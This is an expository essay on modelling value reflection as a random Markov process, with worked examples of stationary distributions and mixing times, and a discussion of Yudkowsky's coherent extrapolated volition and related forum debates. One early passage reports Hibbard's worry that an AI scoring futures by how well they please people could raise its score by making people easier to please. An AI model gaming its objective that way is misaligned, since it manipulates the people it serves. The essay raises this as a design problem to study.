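# Value reflection as a random process: stationary distributions instead of fixed endpoints

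## Fixed points, random processes and long-run distributions

Value reflection is the process by which people revise what they care about as they learn new facts, consider new arguments, notice conflicts between their commitments, and think things over. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, because several researchers have proposed that a powerful AI should serve the values people would hold after a great deal of reflection, rather than the values they hold when the system is switched on. The best known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. People who discuss such proposals usually picture reflection as ending in a set of values that more thinking would not change.

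That picture leaves little room for chance. Someone who reads the same two books in the opposite order, or talks with a persuasive friend at an impressionable moment, may come away with different convictions. If chance enters at each step, the starting point determines at most how probable each result is. The questions are then whether the starting point still matters after many steps, how fast its influence fades, and what the long-run probabilities depend on. Levin and Peres's textbook *Markov Chains and Mixing Times* dates the mathematics for answering them to 1906, when Andrei Markov first studied the processes now named after him.

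One reason to aim an AI at reflected values is that some of what people want rests on false beliefs, and they would want something else if they learned better. Another is that values become outdated. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether anyone would want the present world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and he expected people in the future to feel the same way about an AI that still enforced ours. He would have the AI relearn people's values at regular intervals and redefine its utility function, the numerical score by which it ranks outcomes, to match. Such an AI would follow any change in human values, whether the reasons for it were good or bad. Extrapolation instead tries to work out what people would value with better information and more thought.

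Hibbard also saw a danger in consulting future people. If an AI scores each possible future by how well it pleases the people living in it, the AI can raise the score by making them easier to please. So he has present people evaluate the futures, and moves the "present" forward as time passes. A designer who prefers extrapolation faces a similar difficulty, because not every change people undergo as they think is an improvement. That designer also needs an account of how each step of reflection changes values.

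### A small model of reflection

A *value state* is a complete description of what a person or group values at one moment, as far as it affects the next step of reflection. *Extrapolation* means working out what someone would value after more knowledge and reflection, by following value states forward from the present one. A *fixed point* is a value state that reflection leaves unchanged.

In this example, a person has only three possible value states. State 1 is a settled loyalty to their own community, state 3 is a settled impartial concern for everyone, and state 2 is indecision between them. The labels are only illustrative, and the numbers below are invented. Each row gives the probability of each next state, given the present one.

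| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loyalty) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 (undecided) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 (impartiality) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Nobody in this model jumps straight from loyalty to impartiality or back. Every conversion passes through a period of indecision.

Suppose a forecaster ignores the chances and assumes that the most likely step always happens. States 1 and 3 are then fixed points, because each leads to itself, and state 2 leads to state 3. Each fixed point is also an *attractor*, a state (or set of states) that reflection settles into. An attractor's *basin* is the set of starting states that lead to it. The basin of state 1 contains only state 1, while the basin of state 3 contains states 2 and 3. On this forecast, the undecided person always becomes impartial and the loyal person never changes.

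Even without randomness, the model shows *path dependence*, meaning that the long-run result depends on the start or on early steps. An AI that extrapolated this way would serve loyalty for one person and impartiality for another, and no amount of further reflection would bring the two together.

### Putting the chances back

The forecaster ignored the 5% chance at each step that a loyal person starts to doubt and the 2% chance that an impartial one does. These omissions are small over one step but large over a hundred. The chance that someone in state 1 stays there for a hundred steps is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

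If we keep the chances, the table describes a *Markov process*, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. Each entry is a *transition probability*, the chance of moving from one value state to another in one step. Levin and Peres also require the table to stay the same at every step. Reflection can violate this condition, for example when a person becomes more stubborn with age and age is not part of the value state.

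The same device deals with most objections of the form "but history matters". If someone's next change of mind depends on what they believed ten years ago, then the old belief belongs in the description of their present value state, which by definition includes everything that affects the next step. This makes the set of states much larger, possibly infinite, and some of the results below hold only for finite sets.

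*Noise* is whatever makes a step of reflection unpredictable, such as chance events, the order of arguments, ties or errors. Levin and Peres separate it from the rest of the process by writing the next state as a function of the present state and a random draw, and they prove that every transition table on a finite set of states can be written this way. In the example, the draw is a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. An undecided person moves to loyalty if the number is at most 0.30, stays undecided if it is between 0.30 and 0.50, and moves to impartiality if it is above 0.50.

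If the random draw has no effect, the next state depends only on the present state. Each row of the table then has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, and the process is an ordinary deterministic map. Modeling reflection as a Markov process is therefore compatible with reflection being deterministic. For example, the forecast that always takes the most likely step is a Markov process with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1).

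Hibbard uses "noise" in a milder sense. He notes that individuals assign values to outcomes inconsistently, and expects an average over many people to filter the inconsistencies out. That is reasonable for errors in reporting a value, but noise in a step of reflection also changes the state from which the next step begins, and averaging at the end cannot undo that.

Levin and Peres write about card decks, magnets and hopping frogs, not ethics. Treating their states as value states applies their theorems to a new subject, and this application is only as good as the assumption that reflection moves between value states with fixed probabilities.

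### The stationary distribution, by balancing flows

A *stationary distribution* is a set of probabilities over the states that one more step of the process leaves unchanged. To find the one in the example, imagine a very large crowd of people who all reflect independently by the same table. A fraction x1 of the crowd is in state 1, x2 in state 2 and x3 in state 3. We want fractions that stay the same from one step to the next, even though individuals keep moving between states.

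State 1 exchanges people only with state 2. For x1 to hold steady, the flow out of it must equal the flow into it:

0.05 × x1 = 0.30 × x2, so x1 = 6 × x2.

State 3 also exchanges people only with state 2:

0.02 × x3 = 0.50 × x2, so x3 = 25 × x2.

The fractions add up to 1, so 32 × x2 = 1. This gives x1 = 6/32, x2 = 1/32 and x3 = 25/32, or about 0.19, 0.03 and 0.78. No other set of fractions satisfies the equations.

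Levin and Peres show that, in a process where every state can be reached from every other, the stationary weight of a state is 1 divided by the average number of steps between visits to it. We can use this to check the weight of 1/32 for state 2. From state 2, the process has a 0.2 chance of being back after one step. It has a 0.3 chance of moving to state 1, where it stays for an average of 1/0.05 = 20 steps, so it returns after an average of 21. It has a 0.5 chance of moving to state 3, where it stays for an average of 1/0.02 = 50 steps, so it returns after an average of 51. The overall average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 21 + 0.5 × 51 = 32 steps, which matches the weight of 1/32.

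The weights of states 1 and 3 follow from the same numbers. People who leave indecision go to impartiality five times for every three times they go to loyalty, and they stay in impartiality two and a half times as long as in loyalty. The ratio of the two weights is therefore 5/3 × 5/2 = 25/6. A value state has a high long-run weight when it is easy to enter and hard to leave, and neither property is necessarily connected with being right. The chance of leaving is low both for an insight that people keep because it is true and for a dogma that punishes doubt.

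The stationary distribution depends heavily on the small exit chances. If we swap them, so that 2% of the loyal and 5% of the impartial start to doubt at each step, and leave the rest of the table alone, the most likely steps, the fixed points and their basins don't change. But the stationary distribution becomes 15/26, 1/26 and 10/26, or about 0.58, 0.04 and 0.38, so loyalty now has the majority. An engineer who wanted to act on the long-run weights would therefore have to measure rare events accurately, but could ignore them if only the fixed points mattered.

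### How fast the start loses its influence

A stationary distribution is of limited interest if the process takes too long to get near it. The speed depends on the second eigenvalue of the table, which a smaller example from Levin and Peres illustrates.

A frog lives on two lily pads. Each morning it tosses a coin kept on its present pad and hops to the other pad if the coin lands heads. The east coin lands heads with probability p, the west coin with probability q. In the long run the frog is on the east pad with probability q/(p + q). Levin and Peres find that each morning multiplies the gap between the current probability that the frog is on the east pad and this long-run value by 1 − p − q, which is an eigenvalue of the frog's transition matrix. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.7, so after ten mornings the gap is 0.7 to the power 10, or about 3%, of what it was.

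A table with three states has two such multipliers besides the number 1, which every transition table has. Two facts from linear algebra pin them down. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.95 + 0.20 + 0.98 = 2.13, so the two unknown ones add up to 1.13. They multiply to the determinant, which is 0.162. They are therefore the roots of

λ² − 1.13λ + 0.162 = 0,

which are about 0.9615 and 0.1685. Differences tied to the smaller root are practically gone after three or four steps. What remains shrinks by a factor of 0.9615 per step.

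The quantity that shrinks is how far a person leans toward loyalty compared with the long-run average. This lean can be scored as 1 in state 1, 0.23 in state 2 and −0.25 in state 3. From any state, the expected score one step later is about 0.96 times the present score. From state 1, for example, it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.23 ≈ 0.96.

Levin and Peres define the relaxation time as 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than 1. Here λ is 0.9615, so the relaxation time is about 26 steps. Every 26 steps, the influence of the starting state falls to about 36% of what it was. The next table gives the chance of being in state 3 after various numbers of steps.

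| Start | 10 steps | 26 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| State 2 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| State 3 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

After 26 steps the start is still plainly visible. After 100 it has almost gone.

The *mixing time* is the number of steps until the starting state has almost no effect on the probabilities. Levin and Peres measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. The mixing time is the first step at which the distance from the stationary distribution is at most 1/4 for every starting state. In the example it is 31 steps, and state 1 is the slowest start. Every further 31 steps at least halve the bound. Getting the distance below one percentage point takes 113 steps.

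The arithmetic does not determine how long a step lasts. If each step is one evening's argument, 113 steps take under four months. If each step is a generation of 25 years, they take more than 2,800 years.

### When reflection can stop for good

So far, nobody in the example ever finishes reflecting. Suppose instead that anyone who reaches loyalty or impartiality stays there. The first row of the table becomes (1, 0, 0), the third becomes (0, 0, 1), and the row for indecision doesn't change. States 1 and 3 are now *absorbing states*, which means that nobody who enters them ever leaves.

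Let h be the chance that a person who starts in state 2 ends in state 1. The first step either leads to state 1, with chance 0.30, or leaves the person undecided in state 2, with chance 0.20, where the chance of ending in state 1 is still h. So h = 0.30 + 0.20 × h, which gives h = 0.30/0.80 = 3/8. The chance of ending in state 3 is 0.50/0.80 = 5/8. The person leaves state 2 after 1.25 steps on average. A person who starts in state 1 or state 3 is certain to end there.

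These are *endpoint distributions*, the probabilities of stopping in each absorbing state, which may depend on the starting state. In a familiar example, a gambler bets a dollar at a time on fair coin tosses until she has either n dollars or none. If she starts with k dollars, she reaches n with probability k/n. With a target of 100 dollars, she succeeds one time in five if she starts with 20 and four times in five if she starts with 80. The starting amount still affects the long-run probabilities because the betting stops once she reaches either endpoint.

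An endpoint distribution is also stationary. In the absorbing model, the split (3/8, 0, 5/8) is stationary because nobody moves any more, but so is (1/2, 0, 1/2) and every other split between the two absorbing states. Stationarity therefore doesn't determine the long-run distribution, which depends on the starting mix. If a crowd begins with a third of its members in each state, 11/24 of them end up loyal and 13/24 impartial. A different starting mix can lead to a different split.

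This difference affects what an AI could aim at. A designer who expects reflection to behave like the original table can name one long-run distribution regardless of where people begin. If the designer instead expects it to behave like the absorbing table, the distribution depends on the starting point, so the designer must also say whose starting point counts.

In practice, the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Dividing both exit chances in the original table by ten, to 0.005 and 0.002, hardly changes the stationary distribution, which becomes about 0.19, 0.003 and 0.80, because it depends mostly on the ratio of the exits. The relaxation time, however, rises from 26 steps to about 258. Dividing the original exit chances by 100,000 raises it to about 2.6 million steps. There is still a unique stationary distribution, and the starting state still eventually stops mattering. But over a thousand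 steps, people would leave indecision in a 3/8 to 5/8 split and then stay where they landed, as in the absorbing model. Whether the long-run distribution or the endpoint distribution is the better description depends on how many steps of reflection there will be.

### The general theorem

Levin and Peres prove a Convergence Theorem, which shows that a process with finitely many states behaves like the original table if it meets two conditions. It must be *irreducible*, meaning that it can get from any state to any other in some number of steps, and *aperiodic*, meaning that the possible return times to a state have no common divisor greater than 1. Such a process has exactly one stationary distribution. Its probabilities approach that distribution from every start, and the remaining distance after t steps is at most C × α^t for some constant C and some α below 1.

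Their proof helps explain why the start loses its influence. In the example, every state can reach every other within two steps, and whatever the start, each state's probability after two steps is at least 3.2% of its stationary weight. So we can treat each pair of steps as a random choice between two rules. With probability 0.032, the process draws its next state from the stationary distribution, regardless of its current state. Otherwise it follows some leftover rule. Once a fresh draw has happened, the start is irrelevant, and the chance that none has happened after k pairs of steps is 0.968 to the power k. This argument is conservative, since it guarantees a distance of 1/4 only after 86 steps, when the true figure is 31. But it works for any finite process that meets the conditions, however complicated.

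Without aperiodicity, the probabilities may never converge to the stationary distribution. Suppose both of the frog's coins always land heads, so that it changes pads every morning. There is still a unique stationary distribution, with probability one half on each pad. But a frog that starts on the east pad is there on every even-numbered morning and never on an odd one, so its probabilities never approach one half. The multiplier, 1 − p − q, is −1, so the gap from the stationary probability changes sign each day and never shrinks. In terms of reflection, this is a person who is persuaded by each side of a question in turn. The flip is also a deterministic map with no fixed point, so this person's reflection never comes to rest, even though it has a stationary distribution.

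If the frog tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether to move, the process becomes aperiodic and its stationary distribution stays the same. More generally, an irreducible process is aperiodic if at least one state has some chance of lasting another step. A model of reflection in which people sometimes don't change their minds will usually be aperiodic.

Irreducibility is the condition to worry about. The absorbing table fails it because nobody can get from loyalty to impartiality. Every finite process has at least one stationary distribution. Levin and Peres show that it has only one if and only if it has a single closed class, which is a set of states that the process cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. The absorbing table has two closed classes, {1} and {3}, so it has more than one stationary distribution.

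A Markov process can have a single closed class without being irreducible. Here, a process is *ergodic* if it approaches the same stationary distribution from every starting state, though some authors reserve the word for processes that are irreducible and aperiodic. Suppose only state 3 is absorbing and the 5% exit from state 1 stays open. Every path then eventually ends in state 3, so the process is ergodic, with stationary distribution (0, 0, 1). People usually imagine reflection ending this way, in a single value state that all paths reach. This outcome is a special case of a long-run distribution, with all the weight on one state.

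### One long run and many runs

The probabilities above describe many people reflecting independently, or one person who could reflect many times from the same start. Real people reflect only once and humanity has only one history, so it matters whether the average over many runs is related to what happens over the course of a single run.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) show in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that for ergodic processes on finitely many states, the long-run average along one run equals, with probability 1, the average over many runs at a late step. Their result is for reward sequences, the scores that a learning system collects as it moves from state to state, and it assumes that the states have a single closed class and the process is aperiodic. It covers the example if each step in state 3 earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. About 78% of a large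 crowd is in state 3 at any late moment, and one person who reflects for long enough spends about 78% of their time there. If the process also starts in its stationary distribution, the equality holds at every step, not only at late ones.

A run may have to be very long to estimate the stationary distribution well, because successive states resemble each other and so carry much less information than the same number of separate people would. A bound in Levin and Peres implies that, in the example, a run of 5,200 steps started from the stationary distribution estimates the share of state 3 at least as well as 100 independent draws would, with a typical error of at most about four percentage points. Matching one independent draw may therefore take as many as 52 steps. A run of 30 steps may easily stay in state 3 throughout, and anyone who saw only that run could mistake state 3 for a fixed point.

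The flip passes this test even though its probabilities never settle. The frog spends exactly half its mornings on each pad. A single closed class is enough to make the time average the same on every run, whether or not the process is aperiodic.

With two absorbing states the equality no longer holds. Of many people who start undecided in the absorbing model, 5/8 end up impartial, but each person's long-run share of time spent impartial is either 0 or 1. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that can cut through a crowd or go around it. The short way earns about 89 points per trip on average and the long way 80, but on each trip through the crowd there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. Averaged over many robots on their first trip, the short way is better. But a single robot that keeps taking it will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing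 more; fewer than one in a hundred would survive 500 trips.

Their other main example has no absorbing state. A player stakes all her wealth on repeated fair coin tosses, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% per round because a few players win enormous amounts, while the most likely wealth of any one player shrinks by roughly 5% per round. Treating wealth as the state restores the Markov property, but wealth has no finite list of values to return to and its spread grows without limit, so no stationary distribution forms. The same could happen in a model of reflection where each step adds to the value state and nothing drops out, such as a growing store of considerations that a person has come to care about.

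## Spread in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) used the term "spread" for the unpredictable part of where a person's reflection would lead, and proposed rules for how an AI should handle it. He did not describe reflection as a Markov process, so the comparison with a stationary distribution is not part of his proposal.

### Fred and the dynamic

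Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses and decides to take box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. This extrapolation is small because it adds only one fact to what Fred knows.

Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code he would write for a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI that is good for people. Fred would need new facts and skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Even a successful crash course would take years, which leaves plenty of room for chance. Yudkowsky remarks that Fred would probably write different AIs in different Everett branches, the versions of the world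 that separate at chance quantum events according to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. So even if Fred's starting point and education are fixed, there may be no single AI that he "would" write.

Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation procedure the *dynamic*. It takes a description of Fred's mind, along with whatever else the AI knows, and returns an estimate of his volition. A dynamic can be a bad one, and Yudkowsky imagines one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. In the full proposal, the dynamic covers all of humankind, including how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together". The AI acts where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, and "coherent" refers to that agreement.

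Yudkowsky describes an extrapolated volition by three quantities, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

*Spread* is the degree to which the volition is unpredictable. A person's volition has no spread if they will predictably want a banana tomorrow or predictably not want one, but it does if they predictably have a 30% chance of wanting one.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, someone is muddled if he would not want a banana after getting it but would complain if he didn't get it. Muddle doesn't require randomness, since a forecaster could be certain of both reactions.

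*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person's present self, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before agreeing. At a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible.

Spread often increases with distance, but not always. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. Including the wish to be a better person in the extrapolation removes the uncertainty in this case. In other cases it adds uncertainty, because someone who is unsure what kind of person to become is also unsure about the thousands of decisions that depend on it.

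### Ignorance and chance

According to Yudkowsky, the 30% chance of wanting a banana can come from three sources. The outcome may depend on quantum events, on settled facts that the AI doesn't know, or on a calculation from known facts that is too long to carry out. The first is a source of real chance, while the other two are kinds of ignorance.

Yudkowsky's definition of spread combines the AI's ignorance with randomness in the person, but better forecasting reduces only the ignorance. Suppose a woman has already decided whether to go running tomorrow, but the AI doesn't know her decision and gives even odds that she will run. If she runs, random events in her brain leave a 50% chance that she will want a banana afterwards. If she doesn't run, the chance is 10%. The AI therefore forecasts a 30% chance. Once it learns her decision, the forecast moves to 50% or 10%, and by assumption nothing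 else it could learn or compute beforehand would improve it.

A common measure of a yes-or-no event's unpredictability is the probability that it will happen times the probability that it won't. This gives 0.21 for a 30% forecast, 0.25 for a 50% forecast and 0.09 for a 10% forecast. Learning about the run lowers the average from 0.21 to 0.17, so about a fifth of the original unpredictability came from ignorance about the run and the rest came from chance.

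More computing power would remove the spread that comes from unfinished calculations, and better observation would remove the spread that comes from missing facts, but neither would remove the spread that comes from quantum chance. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could simulate people perfectly, whatever the computing power, unless the people were running as programs on hardware isolated from the outside world. The AI therefore extrapolates a range of possibilities, and he allows that a definite answer may not exist even in principle.

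Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for humanity's decision where the course of humankind "is not presently predictable", so it matters whether the unpredictability comes from ignorance or from chance. If it comes from ignorance, a faster computer can lead the AI to act on a question that people were going to settle for themselves, although nobody's values have changed. No improvement in the AI can do this if the unpredictability comes from chance. Yudkowsky reduces the problem by guessing that people would want the AI to provide something like emergency first aid, and not to do humanity's work for it. Even so, under his rule, which decisions the AI leaves to us depends partly on how well it can forecast.

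A population's views can be predictable even when chance affects each person's. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition after a perfect extrapolation. If each person independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, about 2,700 people would be enough for a forecast that precise. But people influence each other, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include this. Suppose a single unpredictable event, such as the appearance of a persuasive book, had an 80% chance of leading nearly everyone to agree, and otherwise nearly no one would. The expected share would still be about 80%, but the actual share would be close to 100% or close to zero, and including more people would not narrow the forecast.

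### What the AI does when spread is high

Yudkowsky's first rule is that as spread, muddle and distance increase, the AI's reasons to bring something about should weaken faster than its reasons to prevent something. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% probability of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we could understand. He thinks this would not justify encouraging people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

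Expected value alone would not produce this asymmetry, because an 80% chance of a huge gain would also justify a good deal of encouragement if that encouragement burdened present-day people little. Yudkowsky gives two other grounds. One is that ruling out a narrow slice of possible futures takes less influence than steering humanity into one, which gives up all the others. The other is trust. He wants much more predictability and agreement before the AI follows a positive instruction that nobody alive can understand, but he would have it listen to a warning of predictable regret even from a very distant self.

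The second rule covers cases where the forecast is too poor. Yudkowsky uses "chaos" to mean both spread and muddle. When the chaos is too high, a young Friendly AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the project should fail visibly and safely. He gives no number for how much chaos is too much.

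Yudkowsky says the essay was out of date within two days. He had come to think that he was confusing a starting procedure for asking what humanity wants with a set of rules for a pleasant world to live in. Rules that demand broad agreement before any big step are themselves hard to replace. He therefore moved the rules on coherence and influence, including the asymmetry between warnings and positive steps, into the second category, and allowed them in the starting procedure only if they didn't cause this problem. He kept the refusal to guess, and in the questions and answers at the end of the essay he still rules out forcing a confident answer from a method that has turned out to be inadequate.

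### Several attractors

Chance could also affect the choice of dynamic, because Yudkowsky expects the first dynamic to be replaced by whatever extrapolated humanity would prefer. He suggests that different acceptable starting versions might lead to different self-consistent attractors, each best by its own standard, or might all converge to essentially the same endpoint. He doesn't claim to know which. If there are several attractors, he is content with any that gives people a good place to live.

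Yudkowsky is equally relaxed about trivial causes deciding among them, such as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window or the AI program's random seed (the number that starts its random number generator). He jokes about rolling thirteen dice to choose the seed and then auctioning them on eBay. He is stricter about deliberate selection. Programmers who dislike a result may try another starting version, but they get perhaps three tries in all, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

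Yudkowsky later corrected readers who took "coherent" to mean that extrapolation must give one answer. In a 2008 comment, quoted in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition. "Where there are multiple attractors", it should keep open options that are good enough and not try to decide by itself. In the absorbing version of the three-state example, an undecided person is more likely to end up impartial than loyal. An AI that followed the comment would not treat impartiality as the person's volition for that reason alone. It would try to preserve a future that the person could accept whether they became impartial or loyal.

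Yudkowsky's fullest later account is *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on Arbital, a website that hosted much of his writing about alignment. In its example, an AI might find that almost everyone's extrapolated volition would still include not being turned into paperclips, while their extrapolated tastes in pizza toppings remained widely scattered. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If it found no agreement on anything, Yudkowsky would suspect that its designers had defined extrapolation badly.

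The same account has a rule for an individual whose answer depends on small details. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to explain that these preferences go in a circle and find out what the person would then ask for. If the answer varied wildly with the wording of the explanation, Yudkowsky would rather turn to a question with a stable answer than average over the unstable ones. For example, he might use the topping they would pick from all three at once, or let them choose for themselves.

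He also became more cautious about attempting the proposal. On Arbital he calls it a target for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with something complicated, and says it might suit a project's second AI but not its first. LessWrong hosts the same text as Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last edited on 19 August 2023. A note he added in 2023 concerns Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which people's volitions (or competing ethical theories) bargain over what to do. In Bostrom's original version, if bargaining fails, a lottery makes one participant dictator.

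Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that this lottery gives great power to anyone who wants to ruin things for everyone else. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and the other 99% would create heaven. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority. They would rather accept a future worth nothing, so the 1% can demand nearly everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from such a lottery, and added that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't implement the proposal anyway. A plan to draw the AI's values at random from a set of endpoints would have the same problem, since a small probability of a terrible draw can outweigh everything else.

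### What is missing for a stationary distribution

Spread at a given distance is a forecast distribution over what someone would want if they had changed by that much. To derive a stationary distribution from it, one would need a rule for each step, a way of counting steps, and some reason to think that the probabilities converge.

Yudkowsky lists directions of change, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and describes extrapolation through imagined cases, such as inserting new knowledge into your mind, having you think for a year, or watching your opinions develop over fifty years. He gives no rule for a single step and no probabilities for moving from one value state to another. The dynamic may also rewrite itself, so a modeler who wanted a single transition table would have to include the current dynamic in the value state. The set of states would then include every possible way of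 extrapolating people.

Distance is a poor measure of how long someone has reflected. It depends on how hard a result is to explain to the present person, so a year of reflection may take one person a short distance and another a long one. Someone could also reflect for years and return to their original view, ending at zero distance.

The essay comes closest to a long-run claim in a remark about wisdom. Yudkowsky says that you cannot define wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser, because that is circular. You can, however, ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then ask what definition that wiser self would choose, and so on, until the answers reach a "steady state". This steady state is a fixed point, meaning that someone who was wise by that definition would choose the same definition again. Yudkowsky doesn't say that every starting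 point leads to the same steady state, and he insists that the extrapolation begin from "the foothills of your current self".

Yudkowsky's rules would stop the AI from relying much on values that no longer depend on the starting state. In the ergodic three-state example, the influence of the starting state has almost gone after 100 steps. If those steps also took people far beyond anything they could now understand, his rules would let the AI treat the result as a warning, but hardly ever as a reason for positive action. A designer who wanted the AI to serve the long-run distribution would have to drop this restriction or show that people can reach that distribution at a short or medium distance.

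Ignorance can also produce a forecast that looks like a stationary distribution. Suppose that reflection is deterministic, that loyal people stay loyal and that everyone else becomes impartial at the first step. If an AI gives a particular person a 30% chance of being loyal now, its forecast will be 30% loyal and 70% impartial after every step. These probabilities satisfy the definition of a stationary distribution, but they reflect only the AI's uncertainty about the person's present values. If the AI knew those values, it could predict the outcome with certainty.

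Ignorance about the process itself causes a subtler error. The long-run probability of impartiality is about 0.78 in the original three-state table and about 0.38 when the two exit chances are swapped. An AI that gave the two tables even odds would forecast 0.58 for the distant future, which matches neither table's long-run probability. The AI would have to find out which table applies to correct this, because extrapolating further would not help.

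### Orderly and chaotic reflection

In an informal forum discussion of whether chance in reflection eventually fades, one commenter divides reflection into a regular and a chaotic kind. Regular reflection resembles a statistician's handling of evidence, in that it converges and the order in which considerations arrive does not matter. In chaotic reflection, a person or AI has learned many rules, including rules about rules, finds them unsatisfactory, and tries to generalize them into something consistent. The result depends on which rule is applied first. The commenter claims that even if reflection eventually becomes regular, the first steps are sure to be chaotic.

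A deterministic mind can be chaotic in this sense if it is so sensitive to order that nobody can predict it in practice, which means this kind of spread falls under ignorance. If the commenter is right about the early steps, and regular reflection then preserves their results, early accidents permanently affect the distribution of endpoints. A reply questioned whether early results deserve such weight, since a later and better understanding might reinterpret commitments the person made in the confused period, in which case the chaos would have no lasting effect.

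A similar disagreement appears in the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a LessWrong post from May 2026. One commenter considers someone who dislikes beer but could learn to enjoy it. He would be glad to have learned, but he won't miss it if he never does. The commenter sees both outcomes as stable, with the person's history determining which one he reaches. Another replies that this kind of path dependence mostly comes from not thinking things through. People interpret new information in light of what they learned earlier but then neglect to reinterpret the earlier information, which Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, does not justify.

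That reply, if correct, supports Yudkowsky's hope that faster and better thinking brings convergence. It is more convincing for beliefs than for tastes. Two people who start with the same beliefs and update correctly on the same evidence will agree, whatever order they receive it in. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether someone should acquire a taste for beer.

The same thread raises the problem of small errors adding up. A person who can modify themselves might make thousands of changes, each a reasonable compromise, and become someone who is satisfied with the result but would horrify their original self. The commenter suggests testing changes in isolation before adopting them, with short tests to catch obvious mistakes and long ones to catch slow drift. If the changes were independent and had no preferred direction, the typical drift after 10,000 of them would be about 100 times the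 size of one change, and it would keep growing. In an ergodic process, something eventually pulls people back and the spread levels off. Yudkowsky doesn't say which he expects.

An undated forum post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, predicts that people's values will move apart as extrapolation continues. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may behave much alike in daily life, but they would design very different universes if they had complete power. The post proposes finding the common ground first and extrapolating afterwards. The people in these examples already have different values, which everyday life hides and extrapolation would reveal. The prediction may therefore be compatible with everyone reflecting by the same transition table, even though the gap between two people's probability distributions could then never widen. Further reflection might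 or might not reduce the differences.

Different endpoints might still have enough in common for an AI to act on. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a post from spring 2026, concedes that people may diverge radically as they reflect, but guesses that the vast majority, including most of those we call bad, would want a world full of flourishing beings. Several replies object that some people enjoy cruelty and might endorse it even after long reflection. Both sides argue from impressions of human character and have no data on how anyone's values change over many steps of reflection.

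## Reflective equilibrium simulated with random choices

Philosophers have long had a rough rule for a single step of reflection, which Yudkowsky did not give. In *reflective equilibrium*, a method for justifying views, a person goes back and forth between particular judgments and general principles, revising each to fit the other until they agree. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, starts from Nelson Goodman's account of the idea in logic, where people drop a rule that allows an inference they can't accept, and drop an inference that breaks a rule they want to keep. John Rawls named the method and used it in *A Theory of Justice* to defend principles for a just society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats moral and political philosophy as its archetypal setting.

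Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example based on the trolley problem. A person starts with three judgments. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second. The person could keep the principle and give up the second judgment, or look for a different principle. Goodman's description of reflective equilibrium doesn't settle which.

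### Commitments, theory and a score

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) replaced the rough description with rules that a computer can follow. The model begins with a list of sentences on some topic and a set of arguments that determine which sentences imply which. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts and those it rejects, and it may have no view on the rest. The agent also has a *theory*, a set of sentences that serve as principles. The theory must be consistent with all the arguments. The commitments may contain hidden contradictions, but the agent never accepts and rejects the same sentence.

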